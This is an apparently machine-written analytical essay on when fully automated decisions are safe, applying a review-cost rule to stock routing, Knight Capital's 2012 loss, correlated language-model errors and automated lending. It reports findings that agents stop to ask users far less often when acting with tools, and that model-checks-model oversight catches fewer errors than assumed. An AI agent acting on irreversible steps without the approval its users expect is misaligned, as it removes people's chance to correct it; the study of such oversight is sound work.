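# Do the conditions that made fully automated decisions work hold for AI agents?

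## The five conditions and why each should matter

A fully automated decision is one that software makes and carries out without human review. Such decisions are common in business. Software chooses which exchange a broker sends a customer's stock order to, sets the price of an airline seat based on how full the plane is, and shuts down part of a power grid when the load surges. Human review means that a person checks a decision before it takes effect and can change it. Reading a log of yesterday's trades is not review in this sense, because the trades have already gone through.

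An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents check with their users, describes agents that already manage people's email, calendars and files, buy things for them and change their code. Each message or purchase is a small decision, and if the user sees it only afterwards, the agent has made it alone, as trading software does with a stock order.

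According to a common explanation, firms could take people out of decisions like stock routing because five conditions held. The decisions are urgent, so waiting for a person does some harm (latency). There are a great many of them. A single mistake does little harm, and there is a limit to how much it can do. Real-world results soon show whether a past decision was right (outcome feedback). The information arrives in a fixed format with a known set of possible values (standardized inputs). The claim tested here is that these conditions explain where human review disappeared, with firms dropping it successfully where the conditions held and keeping it or coming to regret dropping it elsewhere. If the claim is right, scoring AI agents on the same conditions should indicate which of their decisions can go without review.

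### Where the list comes from

The list is a composite, and part of it comes from *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age*, a 2005 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by the management researchers Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris. The article argued that a technology futurists had awaited for decades was finally at work in a variety of industries. In earlier attempts, companies had struggled to extract specialists' knowledge for expert systems and keep it up to date, and doctors had shown little interest in having machines diagnose their patients. The decision-support tools of the 1970s only advised, and they needed skilled users. MIT Sloan Management Review's summary describes the newer systems as built into the normal flow of work, sensing online data, applying codified rules and deciding with minimal human intervention.

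Davenport stated the conditions most openly in a column, CIO's *Decision Evolution*. He wrote that companies mostly used automated decision systems for frequent, very rapid decisions, based on information available online, in fairly structured domains with well-understood factors. These conditions cover volume, speed and standardized inputs, but not how much harm a wrong decision does or how soon anyone finds out about it. His examples hint at these missing conditions. Alongside loan offers and truck routes, he listed the choice of drug for a diabetic patient, and he noted that some systems work with an expert such as a doctor, "sometimes for legal or ethical reasons". A textbook treatment of the same research, from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, focuses almost entirely on structure. It treats more structured decisions as easier to automate, so long as the data are available at a reasonable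 cost.

Cost and feedback come from a different literature, on how people delegate to machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave engineers a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists eleven characteristics of a task that matter when delegating it. Two of them recur in most recent work: verifiability, meaning how hard and costly it is to validate the outcome, and reversibility, meaning how far the effects can be undone. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so one can accept it from a party one doesn't trust, while open-ended research is hard to verify. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*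 (2026), on how software teams should decide whether to build an agent, recommends rejecting an agent where the team cannot verify outcomes, or where actions are irreversible or high-stakes, however many arguments favour building one.

Users seem to reason similarly. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and rated each on five-point scales. The moderate-stakes email task produced the sharpest drop in trust (an average of 3.10) and the strongest wish to approve the action first (4.65). A higher-stakes task whose result the students could verify did not have that effect. The sample is too small to settle much, but the students were reacting to something other than the size of the stakes.

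Reversibility is nevertheless an awkward condition to use. Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible act that calls for stricter safeguards, yet stock orders are the standard example of decisions that software makes alone. A firm can tolerate an irreversible mistake if it costs only a few dollars. One of the five conditions is therefore small, bounded loss, and the ability to undo an act counts as one way to keep the loss small.

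### The review rule

All five conditions make more sense once one writes down what review costs and what it saves. Let p be the machine's error rate, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, c the cost of the review, and w the cost of the delay that review causes. Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × L. With review it falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the firm also pays c + w. Subtract one from the other, and review pays when

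p × d × L > c + w

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reach nearly the same result. Their expected loss is the product of the probability of a failure, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. If every failure the system executes does harm, the middle term is 1 without a reviewer and 1 − d with one. They prove that the cheapest level of automation falls as severity and the failure rate rise. The paper is theoretical and has no estimates from real deployments. It also assumes that the error rate does not depend on how much a firm automates, which they concede can fail, for instance when a busier system runs into more odd cases.

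Two examples with invented numbers illustrate the rule. In the first, software approves small expense claims and gets 1% of them wrong, each error costs $50, and a reviewer would catch half of the errors. Review saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $50, or $0.25 a claim. If it costs $2 in time and delay, the firm loses $1.75 on every claim it checks. In the second, software signs supply contracts and gets 5% of them wrong, and each error costs $100,000. A reviewer who catches half of the errors saves $2,500 a contract and costs $300. Holding the other numbers fixed, reviewing expense claims would be worthwhile only if each error cost more than $400, and reviewing contracts would be worthwhile unless the software's error rate fell below 0.6%.

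The statistician W. Edwards Deming's "all-or-none" rule for inspecting parts is an older form of the review rule, with d set to 1 and w to zero. According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), the rule is to inspect every incoming part if the fraction of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later, and otherwise to inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each, although only 0.015% were defective and a bad one cost $30 to fix. The break-even defect rate was 1%, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on each set. In another, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake downstream cost $500. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store did best to check them all.

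The television maker also shows that firms don't always follow the review rule. It kept full inspection even though defects occurred at less than a fiftieth of the rate that would have justified it. The rule identifies the cheapest choice for a firm, but the five-condition claim is about what firms actually did.

The simple rule also overstates the value of review, because it ignores the work of fixing a caught error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and chooses how hard to check the result. If the worker catches an error, they must redo the task, which takes effort and may fail too. In the paper's illustrative setting, a success is worth 8 and a failure is worth −6, so turning a failure into a success looks worth 14. But the worker succeeds only three times in four, and redoing the task takes effort valued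 at 5 for the least efficient worker. For that worker, catching an error is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 − 5 = 5.5. For expert work, where the fix can take as long as the original job, the L in the rule should be reduced accordingly.

Huang and colleagues also find that behaviour changes abruptly. A tiny difference in how well two workers can spot errors may lead one to check the AI's output and the other to accept it unread, even if neither is biased or lazy. The worker's best choice may not be best for the institution, since each weighs the losses it would bear itself. Likewise, when a firm applies the review rule, L covers only the firm's own losses and leaves out external losses, which fall on other people.

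### How each condition enters the rule

The need for speed raises w, the cost of delay. In the contract example, review would no longer be worth its cost if waiting cost a further $2,200, but the error rate would still be 5% and each error would still cost $100,000. Speed therefore gives firms a reason to drop review, though it is not evidence that dropping it is safe. When a decision does well on speed and badly on the other conditions, nobody will have time to catch an expensive mistake.

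Volume matters when a firm considers whether to build the system. The rule leaves it out because the rule concerns one decision at a time. A system that costs $1 million adds ten cents to each of ten million decisions and $1,000 to each of a thousand. Volume also supplies data. If the true error rate is 1%, a firm that checks 1,000 decisions can estimate it to within roughly 0.6 percentage points either way, and one that checks a million can estimate it to within about 0.02. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent can spread the building cost over thousands of different tasks, so no single task needs to be common. But data from one task may not help much with another. An agent's record at booking flights, for example, is weak evidence of how well it will amend contracts.

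Bounded loss caps L, either because the stakes are small or because the action can be undone. In Pochampally's example, the instruction is to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a fair reading of the request. Deleting it permanently also fits the wording, but the possible loss is larger. Pochampally's benchmark has 156 short scenarios, 96 of them in matched pairs meant to differ in one feature. Making the action irreversible lowered the rate at which ten current models chose to act without asking by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. These sizes are rough because, as Pochampally cautions, 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to the models, but it mattered to the students in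 *Assistant or Actor?* when combined with irreversibility.

Capping the loss from each decision also does not cap the total loss. Decisions that share a cause, such as the same code, can produce many small losses at once (correlated errors), and the rule does not account for this because it treats decisions one at a time.

Fast feedback lets people measure p, the error rate. Without outcomes, anyone using the rule has to guess it. In the contract example, a manager who believes the rate is 0.5% will drop review, and if the rate is really 5%, the firm will lose $2,200 per contract without noticing. People often confuse feedback with verifiability, but a decision can have either one without the other. A reviewer can verify a proof before anyone acts on it, and easy verification lowers c and raises d. Outcome feedback comes from what happens after someone acts.

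Standardized inputs keep the error rate p stable. An error rate measured last year is useful only if this year's cases resemble last year's. Deming likewise said that his rule holds only while the supplier's process is in statistical control, meaning that its defect rate varies within predictable limits, and that a company that inspects nothing should still sample often enough to know this remains true. Fixed formats help because software can reject inputs that don't fit. An agent that reads free text and web pages has no such check and has little to distinguish an unusual request from any other input.

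None of the five conditions addresses d, the share of errors a reviewer catches, which can change. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people check AI output less carefully under time pressure and heavy mental load, and Tomašev and colleagues expect the same of people who have to read an agent's long chains of reasoning. If the contract reviewer tires and catches 5% of errors instead of the 50% she used to catch, review saves $250 and costs $300, so the rule favours dropping it even though the software has not improved. Some of the pressure to remove reviewers may therefore come from reviewers becoming worse at catching errors.

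### Reviewing some decisions and not others

A firm can automate some decisions in a stream and leave the rest to people. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes insurance systems that settle routine claims and send unusual ones to human processors, and card systems that flag a suspicious purchase so that a person can ring the cardholder. In the insurance example, only the routine claims are fully automated decisions. This arrangement is better than automating every decision or none if the software can tell which cases are risky, because p is then higher among the cases that reach a person.

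Agents could do this by asking their users at the right moments, but Pochampally's results suggest that they do so unreliably. Every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The same models followed written permission rules almost perfectly, so a firm that can list its risky cases in advance is better off than one that relies on the agent's discretion.

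With agents, it is also unclear what counts as one decision. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent errs on 1% of steps, independently, the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Checking every step incurs c and w 20 times. Checking only the finished task incurs them once, but by then the agent has already sent any emails and placed any orders.

### How to score a case

Each case gets one of three marks on each condition. The marks apply to a kind of decision, not to a whole industry, because one firm may automate its pricing but have people review its contracts.

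| Condition | What it changes | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | w, the cost of delay | Waiting for a reviewer costs more than review could save | Delay has a real but bearable cost | The decision can wait hours or days at little cost |
| High volume | Building cost per decision; data on p | Building cost per decision is trivial and similar cases are plentiful | Many decisions, but few of any one kind | Rare or one-off decisions |
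| Small bounded loss | L, the loss per uncaught error | The worst single outcome is small and has a firm ceiling | Typical loss is small, but the ceiling is uncertain or rests on a safeguard that can fail | One error can be very costly, or nobody can name a ceiling |
| Fast outcome feedback | Knowledge of p | Errors show up in time to stop the software before it makes many more | Errors show up late, or only for some decisions | Errors show up after years, or never |
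| Standardized inputs | Stability of p | Fixed format, known set of values | Fixed fields mixed with free text or images | Open-ended text, pages or situations |

Assigning these marks takes judgment, and anyone who does it after learning how a case turned out can make nearly any case fit. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* raises the same worry about agents: unless a team commits in advance to a threshold for using an agent, nothing could show that its decision was wrong. Fixing the scale before looking at the cases partly solves this problem.

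Two kinds of case would count against the claim. In the first, firms fully automate a decision with lasting success even though one condition is unmet, which would mean that condition is unnecessary. In the second, a decision meets all five conditions but still goes to a human reviewer, which would mean that something else, perhaps law or professional habit, keeps people involved. A firm that dropped review while a condition was unmet and then lost heavily is not a counterexample, because the claim predicts trouble in that case.

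The review rule gives some reason to expect automation to succeed in some cases where one of the five conditions is missing. The expected saving on its left side is a product, so one very small term can keep it low even when the others are large. If an error costs a dollar and the software errs on 1% of decisions, a reviewer who catches half of the errors saves an average of half a cent per decision, and no firm will pay for that even if the decision could wait a week. The rule therefore supports a weaker claim than the five-condition list, which is that review should disappear wherever its expected saving is small relative to its cost. Successful automation without urgency would count against the list but not the rule. Lasting success where errors are frequent, costly and easy for a cheap, quick reviewer to catch would count against both.

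## Stock trading: how many small automated decisions became one large loss

When Congress ordered a national market system in 1975, people on exchange floors still handled most trading in US-listed stocks. Stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) kept trading mainly that way until October 2006, when the exchange opened its quotes to fully automated trading. The NYSE's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over roughly the same period, trades in NYSE-listed stocks rose from 2.9 million to 22.1 million a day, and the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. These figures come from the *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010), a review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets.

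A broker's software, called a router, now takes a customer's order (the parent order), splits it into smaller child orders where necessary and decides where to send each one. Nobody looks at a child order before it goes out. In 2009 the destinations included the exchanges, five smaller electronic networks, about 32 dark pools (private venues that do not publish their best prices) and more than 200 brokers that filled orders in-house.

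Routing a small order meets all five conditions. A price can change before a person could read the order, and there are millions of similar orders a day. If a 268-share order in a $40 stock executes at a price 1% worse than the best available, the mistake costs about $107. The venue reports the trade almost at once, so the broker can compare the price with others on offer at that moment. Every order gives the stock, whether to buy or sell, the quantity and sometimes a price limit.

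Automation itself produced part of that score. Trades became smaller and more numerous after software took over, and waiting costs more when everyone else is racing to trade first. The conditions also don't explain the timing of automation well. By 2010, NASDAQ stocks had traded in a highly automated way for more than a decade, while people handled the same kind of order for NYSE stocks until 2006. Rules explain much of the difference. Lou Pastina, who gave the exchange's side in Markets Media, points to the electronic venues that regulators authorised in the 1990s, the switch to prices in pennies in 2000, and Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, which made exchanges route each order to the venue with the best price at that moment. The SEC also credits Regulation NMS, because it stopped requiring other venues to respect prices that only a person on a trading floor could honour.

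### Where people kept trading for longer

Other parts of finance are a fairer test of the five-condition claim. If it is right, people should have kept handling trades that are large, rare or hard to compare for longer, and broadly they did. The Bond Buyer's *Muni market continues to adopt electronic trading* puts the electronic share of trading at nearly 90% for stocks and over 50% for corporate bonds. For municipal bonds, the share stayed in the low double digits for years and has roughly doubled recently. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Why dealers are net short corporate bonds* (2026) gives a similar figure, near 50%, for investment-grade corporate bonds, those issued by safer borrowers.

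A company usually has one main class of stock but may have dozens of bonds, each with its own maturity and interest rate. Just over 11,000 distinct US bonds trade on an average day, according to Crisil Coalition Greenwich. In Europe, ICMA (2026), a bond-market trade association, recorded about 6.3 million corporate bond trades in all of 2025, worth €5.7 trillion. In 2009, NYSE-listed stocks traded that many times in about two hours of an average day. The average European bond trade was worth about €900,000, so a 1% pricing mistake on one costs €9,000. There may be no recent trade in the same bond to reveal the mistake.

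Large stock orders are hard to automate for a different reason. If other traders learn that a fund wants to buy a million shares, the price rises before the fund has finished buying. Some dark pools therefore specialise in matching large buyers and sellers anonymously, and the SEC found that the average trade in some of these pools was as large as 50,000 shares.

| Condition | Small stock order | Large stock order | Corporate bond trade |
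|---|---|---|---|
| Need for speed | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| High volume | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Small bounded loss | Met | Not met | Partly met |
| Fast outcome feedback | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Standardized inputs | Met | Met | Partly met |

The weaker scores delayed automation but did not prevent it. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Is Trusting Bots With Biggest Corporate Bond Trades* (2026) reports Barclays' estimate that about 35% of investment-grade trades of $5 million or more now go through electronic requests for quotes or portfolio trades (sales of many bonds as one package), up from 7% a little less than a decade ago. The loss condition did not improve, since a $5 million trade is as large as before. The input probably did, since an electronic request puts into fixed fields what a trader used to say on the phone.

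Electronic trading can still involve human decisions. For example, a trader can send a request to several dealers on a screen and then choose among the replies. The electronic shares above are therefore upper limits on how much trading happens with no person deciding. Fully automated tools do exist, and The DESK's *Electronic credit volumes stay firm in February* mentions record volume in one run by the trading platform Tradeweb.

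Firms adapted large stock orders to software by splitting them up. An algorithm sells a million shares as thousands of small child orders, each of which meets the conditions for full automation. But the parent instruction, which sets how much to sell, how fast and at what price, is still one large decision, and a mistake in it affects every child order.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed stocks in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, alone accounted for 1% or more. The details below come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

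The fault began years earlier. In 2003 Knight stopped using a routing function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg used a counter of the shares already traded to stop sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders after the parent order was full.

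In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join an NYSE programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed.

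At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, as early orders came in, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that included the name SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag set off Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for each customer order it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight's technology staff looked for the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and the old code on those servers began sending child orders continuously too.

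While processing 212 customer orders, the defective code produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million cap on its total position, but Knight had not connected the cap to the software that entered orders. The final position was more than 3,000 times the cap. It grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes, so an automatic stop would have acted within seconds. Knight relied instead on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not display the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw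 the account filling up at the opening but could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

Having a person review each order would not have been a sensible remedy. The average trade was for about 100 shares and lost about $115. A person checking one trade every ten seconds would have needed about 11,000 hours to check them all. The SEC named controls that Knight lacked and that would have taken less work, such as comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or having a second person confirm that the new code was on every server.

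That second control is human review of a different decision, whether to install new code on a router. Such installations are rare, can wait a day, and can cost a firm hundreds of millions of dollars if they go wrong, so they do badly on three of the five conditions. Suppose the check cost $500 and had an even chance of catching the mistake. With $460 million at stake, the check would be justified under the review rule if the chance of such a mistake were more than about one in 460,000. Automating millions of small decisions had moved the risk into a few large ones, and Knight had no reviewer for those either.

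Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons.

Knight's trades also affected other traders. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%, so others trading those stocks got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

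Routing small orders met all five conditions, yet the claim did not predict the enormous loss that followed. Meeting the conditions therefore does not guarantee that full automation is safe.

### Why a small loss per decision does not bound the total

To see how much correlated errors add to the total, suppose a firm makes n decisions, the loss from each has variance σ², and the correlation between the losses from any two is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

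variance of the total = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation of the total is σ√n. With 10,000 decisions and σ = $50, that is $5,000. If ρ is instead 0.01, knowing one loss barely helps predict another, but the term in brackets becomes about 101, and its square root is about ten. The standard deviation of the total rises to about $50,000, although each decision is as risky as before.

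The same formula gives an effective number of independent decisions, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.01, this number is 99 for 10,000 decisions and 100 for a million, so beyond a certain point, adding more decisions no longer averages out the risk.

Correlated errors make a high volume of decisions less useful for measuring the error rate. With a 1% error rate, a check of a million decisions has a margin of error of 0.02 percentage points only if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors is 0.01, the margin is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the error rate.

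Knight's case was worse than the formula implies. The affected orders shared one defect, so their errors were almost perfectly correlated. The defect also turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades, whereas the formula takes the number of decisions, n, as fixed. If a fault can increase the number of orders, a limit on the loss from each order cannot bound the total loss. That requires a limit on the total that still works when the router fails.

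### When many firms move together

Automated decisions can also become correlated across firms that share no code. In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that used computer models to buy some stocks and sell others short suffered unprecedented losses. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) proposes that at least one large fund or trading desk had sold off its portfolio in a hurry, possibly to meet a lender's demand for cash. Other funds held similar portfolios, so the sales pushed prices against them, and some probably sold in turn. A follow-up with the same main title dates one sell-off to a 45-minute period on 1 August and another to the morning of 6 August. It also finds that firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell withdrew starting on 8 August.

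According to a summary by CXO Advisory, the losses were between 5% and 30% in one month, and Khandani and Lo call their evidence largely circumstantial. If they are right, a fund with accurate models and sound code could still have lost heavily, because its risk depended on what other funds owned.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was faster. Share indices already down more than 4% that afternoon fell a further 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the staffs of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, traced the fall to a sale of 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, according to an extract in TraderPlanet,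 and Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as the fund manager Waddell & Reed.

The seller's algorithm aimed for sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. That rule works badly in a panic, because the algorithm sells more when others trade more, even as the price falls. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader could have sold the contracts as one block, given them to a broker or handled the sale personally. The sale was only about 1.3% of that day's E-Mini trading, so it probably could not have caused such a fall unless many other traders also sold or pulled back. Some shares briefly traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

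### Limits on the total and trading halts

Regulators required controls on brokers' orders rather than bringing back human review of each one. The SEC proposed its market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look wrong or duplicated. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, with extra time for some requirements, so the rule already applied to Knight when its router failed. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule.

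Trading halts deal with the market-wide version of the problem. The SEC was already considering stock-by-stock circuit breakers in 2010, when a hedge-fund trade group, the Managed Funds Association (2010), commented on the proposal. US exchanges now pause trading in a stock when its price stays outside a band around its recent average. If the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, the exchanges normally halt all stock trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to work out what is happening.

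Both measures leave individual decisions to software and limit the total. Software enforces the broker's limit because a person could not act in time. The halts bring people back, but only after something has gone wrong. Stock trading therefore supports full automation, but with a sixth requirement, a limit on total exposure that does not depend on the system being limited.

### Do language models share errors more than people do?

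Knight's servers ran the same code, and the funds of 2007 held similar portfolios. AI agents could have both problems, because many firms use models from a few suppliers, which train them in similar ways.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting only errors matters because two good models will often agree just by being right. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60% of these questions, against 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design.

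The pattern persists in current models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the formula above, the three models together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different suppliers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for how hard weaker models found each case left the correlation almost unchanged, which suggests that shared difficulty does not explain it.

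Correlated errors weaken a popular substitute for human review, having one model check another. Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.56. When the first is wrong, the chance that the second is also wrong is 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%. A firm that assumed the errors were independent would expect the second model to catch 92% of the first's errors, but it would catch only about 40%.

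Adding more models helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (Chen, 2026) shows that correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. On a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 suppliers, failed together 5.2% of the time, against 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 of 330 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

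Averaging many answers from the same model has the same limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested teams of small models on estimating uncertain quantities. Apart from each model's average error on a question, the errors were close to independent from one answer to the next. Averaging removes that random part but leaves any mistake the model makes consistently.

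The size of the effect varies with the models and the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, were almost uncorrelated (0.12) across 62 tasks, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. Choosing models by their measured errors may therefore work better than choosing them by supplier.

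There is less evidence comparing models with people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people from earlier work, but did not measure people on the same questions, so the numbers are hard to compare. The measure also counts shared uncertainty as shared error. Two forecasters who both say 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither is biased. Spiro also found that human forecasters showed a similar pattern of errors across topics before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that models may have learned some of their mistakes from people.

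*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that AI agents converged on similar profit-maximizing choices, while people's choices were noisy and varied. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites market simulations in which agents' behaviour varied much less than that of human participants. On balance, language models probably share errors more than people do, though how much more is unclear. People's decisions can also be highly correlated, as they were at the funds in 2007.

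### What shared errors could do in a market

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Andrew Lo, who had also studied the losses of August 2007, tested seven models in 64 simulated trading scenarios. The study removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. The remaining behaviour was more correlated among more capable models, and sharing a supplier made no significant difference to the correlation. As the number of decisions grows, the variance of their average falls only to ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between decisions and σ² is the variance of a single model. In this test, that limit was about half of σ².

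In a simulated market, correlation did no harm as long as the models had good information. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then told every agent, in the same commentary, that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and that they should trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, the gap between price and true value was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The simulation ran only three times per setting, and the commentary was closer to a coordinated deception than to ordinary bad news.

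Other simulations, in which nobody misleads the models, have had conflicting results. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that models kept prices near true value and seldom produced the booms and crashes that human participants do, but *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some models form speculative bubbles.

None of these studies gives the ρ a firm would need to calculate its total risk. They mostly measure whether different models get the same question wrong, but a firm running 10,000 tasks needs to know whether one agent's errors on different tasks occur together. The measured correlations matter most when many agents face the same situation, such as the same false news story or the same malicious web page.

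Such situations would be more common if firms relied on a few suppliers. If thousands of firms use one model, a faulty update could give them all the same defect on the same day, even if each firm's code is sound. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and every firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were probably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

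A firm can cap its own exposure, and the market access rule now requires brokers to do so, but a firm cannot see how many others are making the same mistake. Many designs for AI trading agents lack even the firm-level protection. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) found that none of the academic designs it rated implemented the controls that market rules require. It also simulated how correlated decisions by such agents can lead to a crash.

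## Automated lending and Zillow's house buying: two tests of slow feedback

A broker learns almost immediately what price its router got for an order. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a borrower will default, and a company that buys houses to resell them waits weeks or months for each sale. Many lenders have still let software approve loans on its own for years. Zillow, a US property website, tried buying houses at prices set largely by software and gave up in November 2021 after three and a half years. Lending has slower feedback than house buying, so if full automation required fast feedback, lending should have failed first.

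### How software approves a loan

Most Americans who borrow to buy a car apply through the dealer. According to *When Models Fail* (Khoei 2025), a job-market paper that has not been peer reviewed, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, with the buyer's income, housing costs and details of the car. Each lender usually gets a credit bureau report that includes a FICO score, which summarises how reliably the person has repaid past debts. Many lenders add a score of their own. Software then checks the scores along with ratios such as loan-to-value, the size of the loan divided by the value of the car.

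Lending software approves a loan application, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. It usually approves applicants with clean credit histories who want modest loans, and usually rejects those with low scores and heavy debts. It refers applications that fall outside the limits for automatic approval, and those with missing or inconsistent data, such as a Social Security number that doesn't match the address. The analyst judges the application separately, without seeing everything behind the software's recommendation. Only the approvals and rejections made without an analyst are fully automated decisions.

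Lenders in the same market automate to very different degrees. In Khoei's data, Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit rely almost entirely on software, Nissan's finance arm has people decide more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank uses only people. These shares barely changed between 2018 and 2022. All these firms make the same kind of decision, so the five conditions can't explain why some automated it and others didn't.

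### Fitting a model when defaults arrive late

To build a model that predicts default, a lender takes loans old enough to have known outcomes, marks each one as repaid or defaulted, and estimates how the outcome varied with factors such as credit score, income and loan size. It leaves some loans out of the estimate and checks the model's predictions against their outcomes.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) built a model to predict defaults for their analysis in *Rise of the Machines*, a study of one car lender. According to their online appendix, they used more than 15 years of the lender's past loans, fitting the model on 70% of the sample and testing it on the other 30%. The best version scored 0.71 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that, given one loan that defaulted and one that didn't, the model rates the defaulted loan as riskier 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin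 toss. That is a modest result for any single borrower, but it can be enough for a lender that knows roughly how many borrowers in a group will default and charges them enough to cover the losses.

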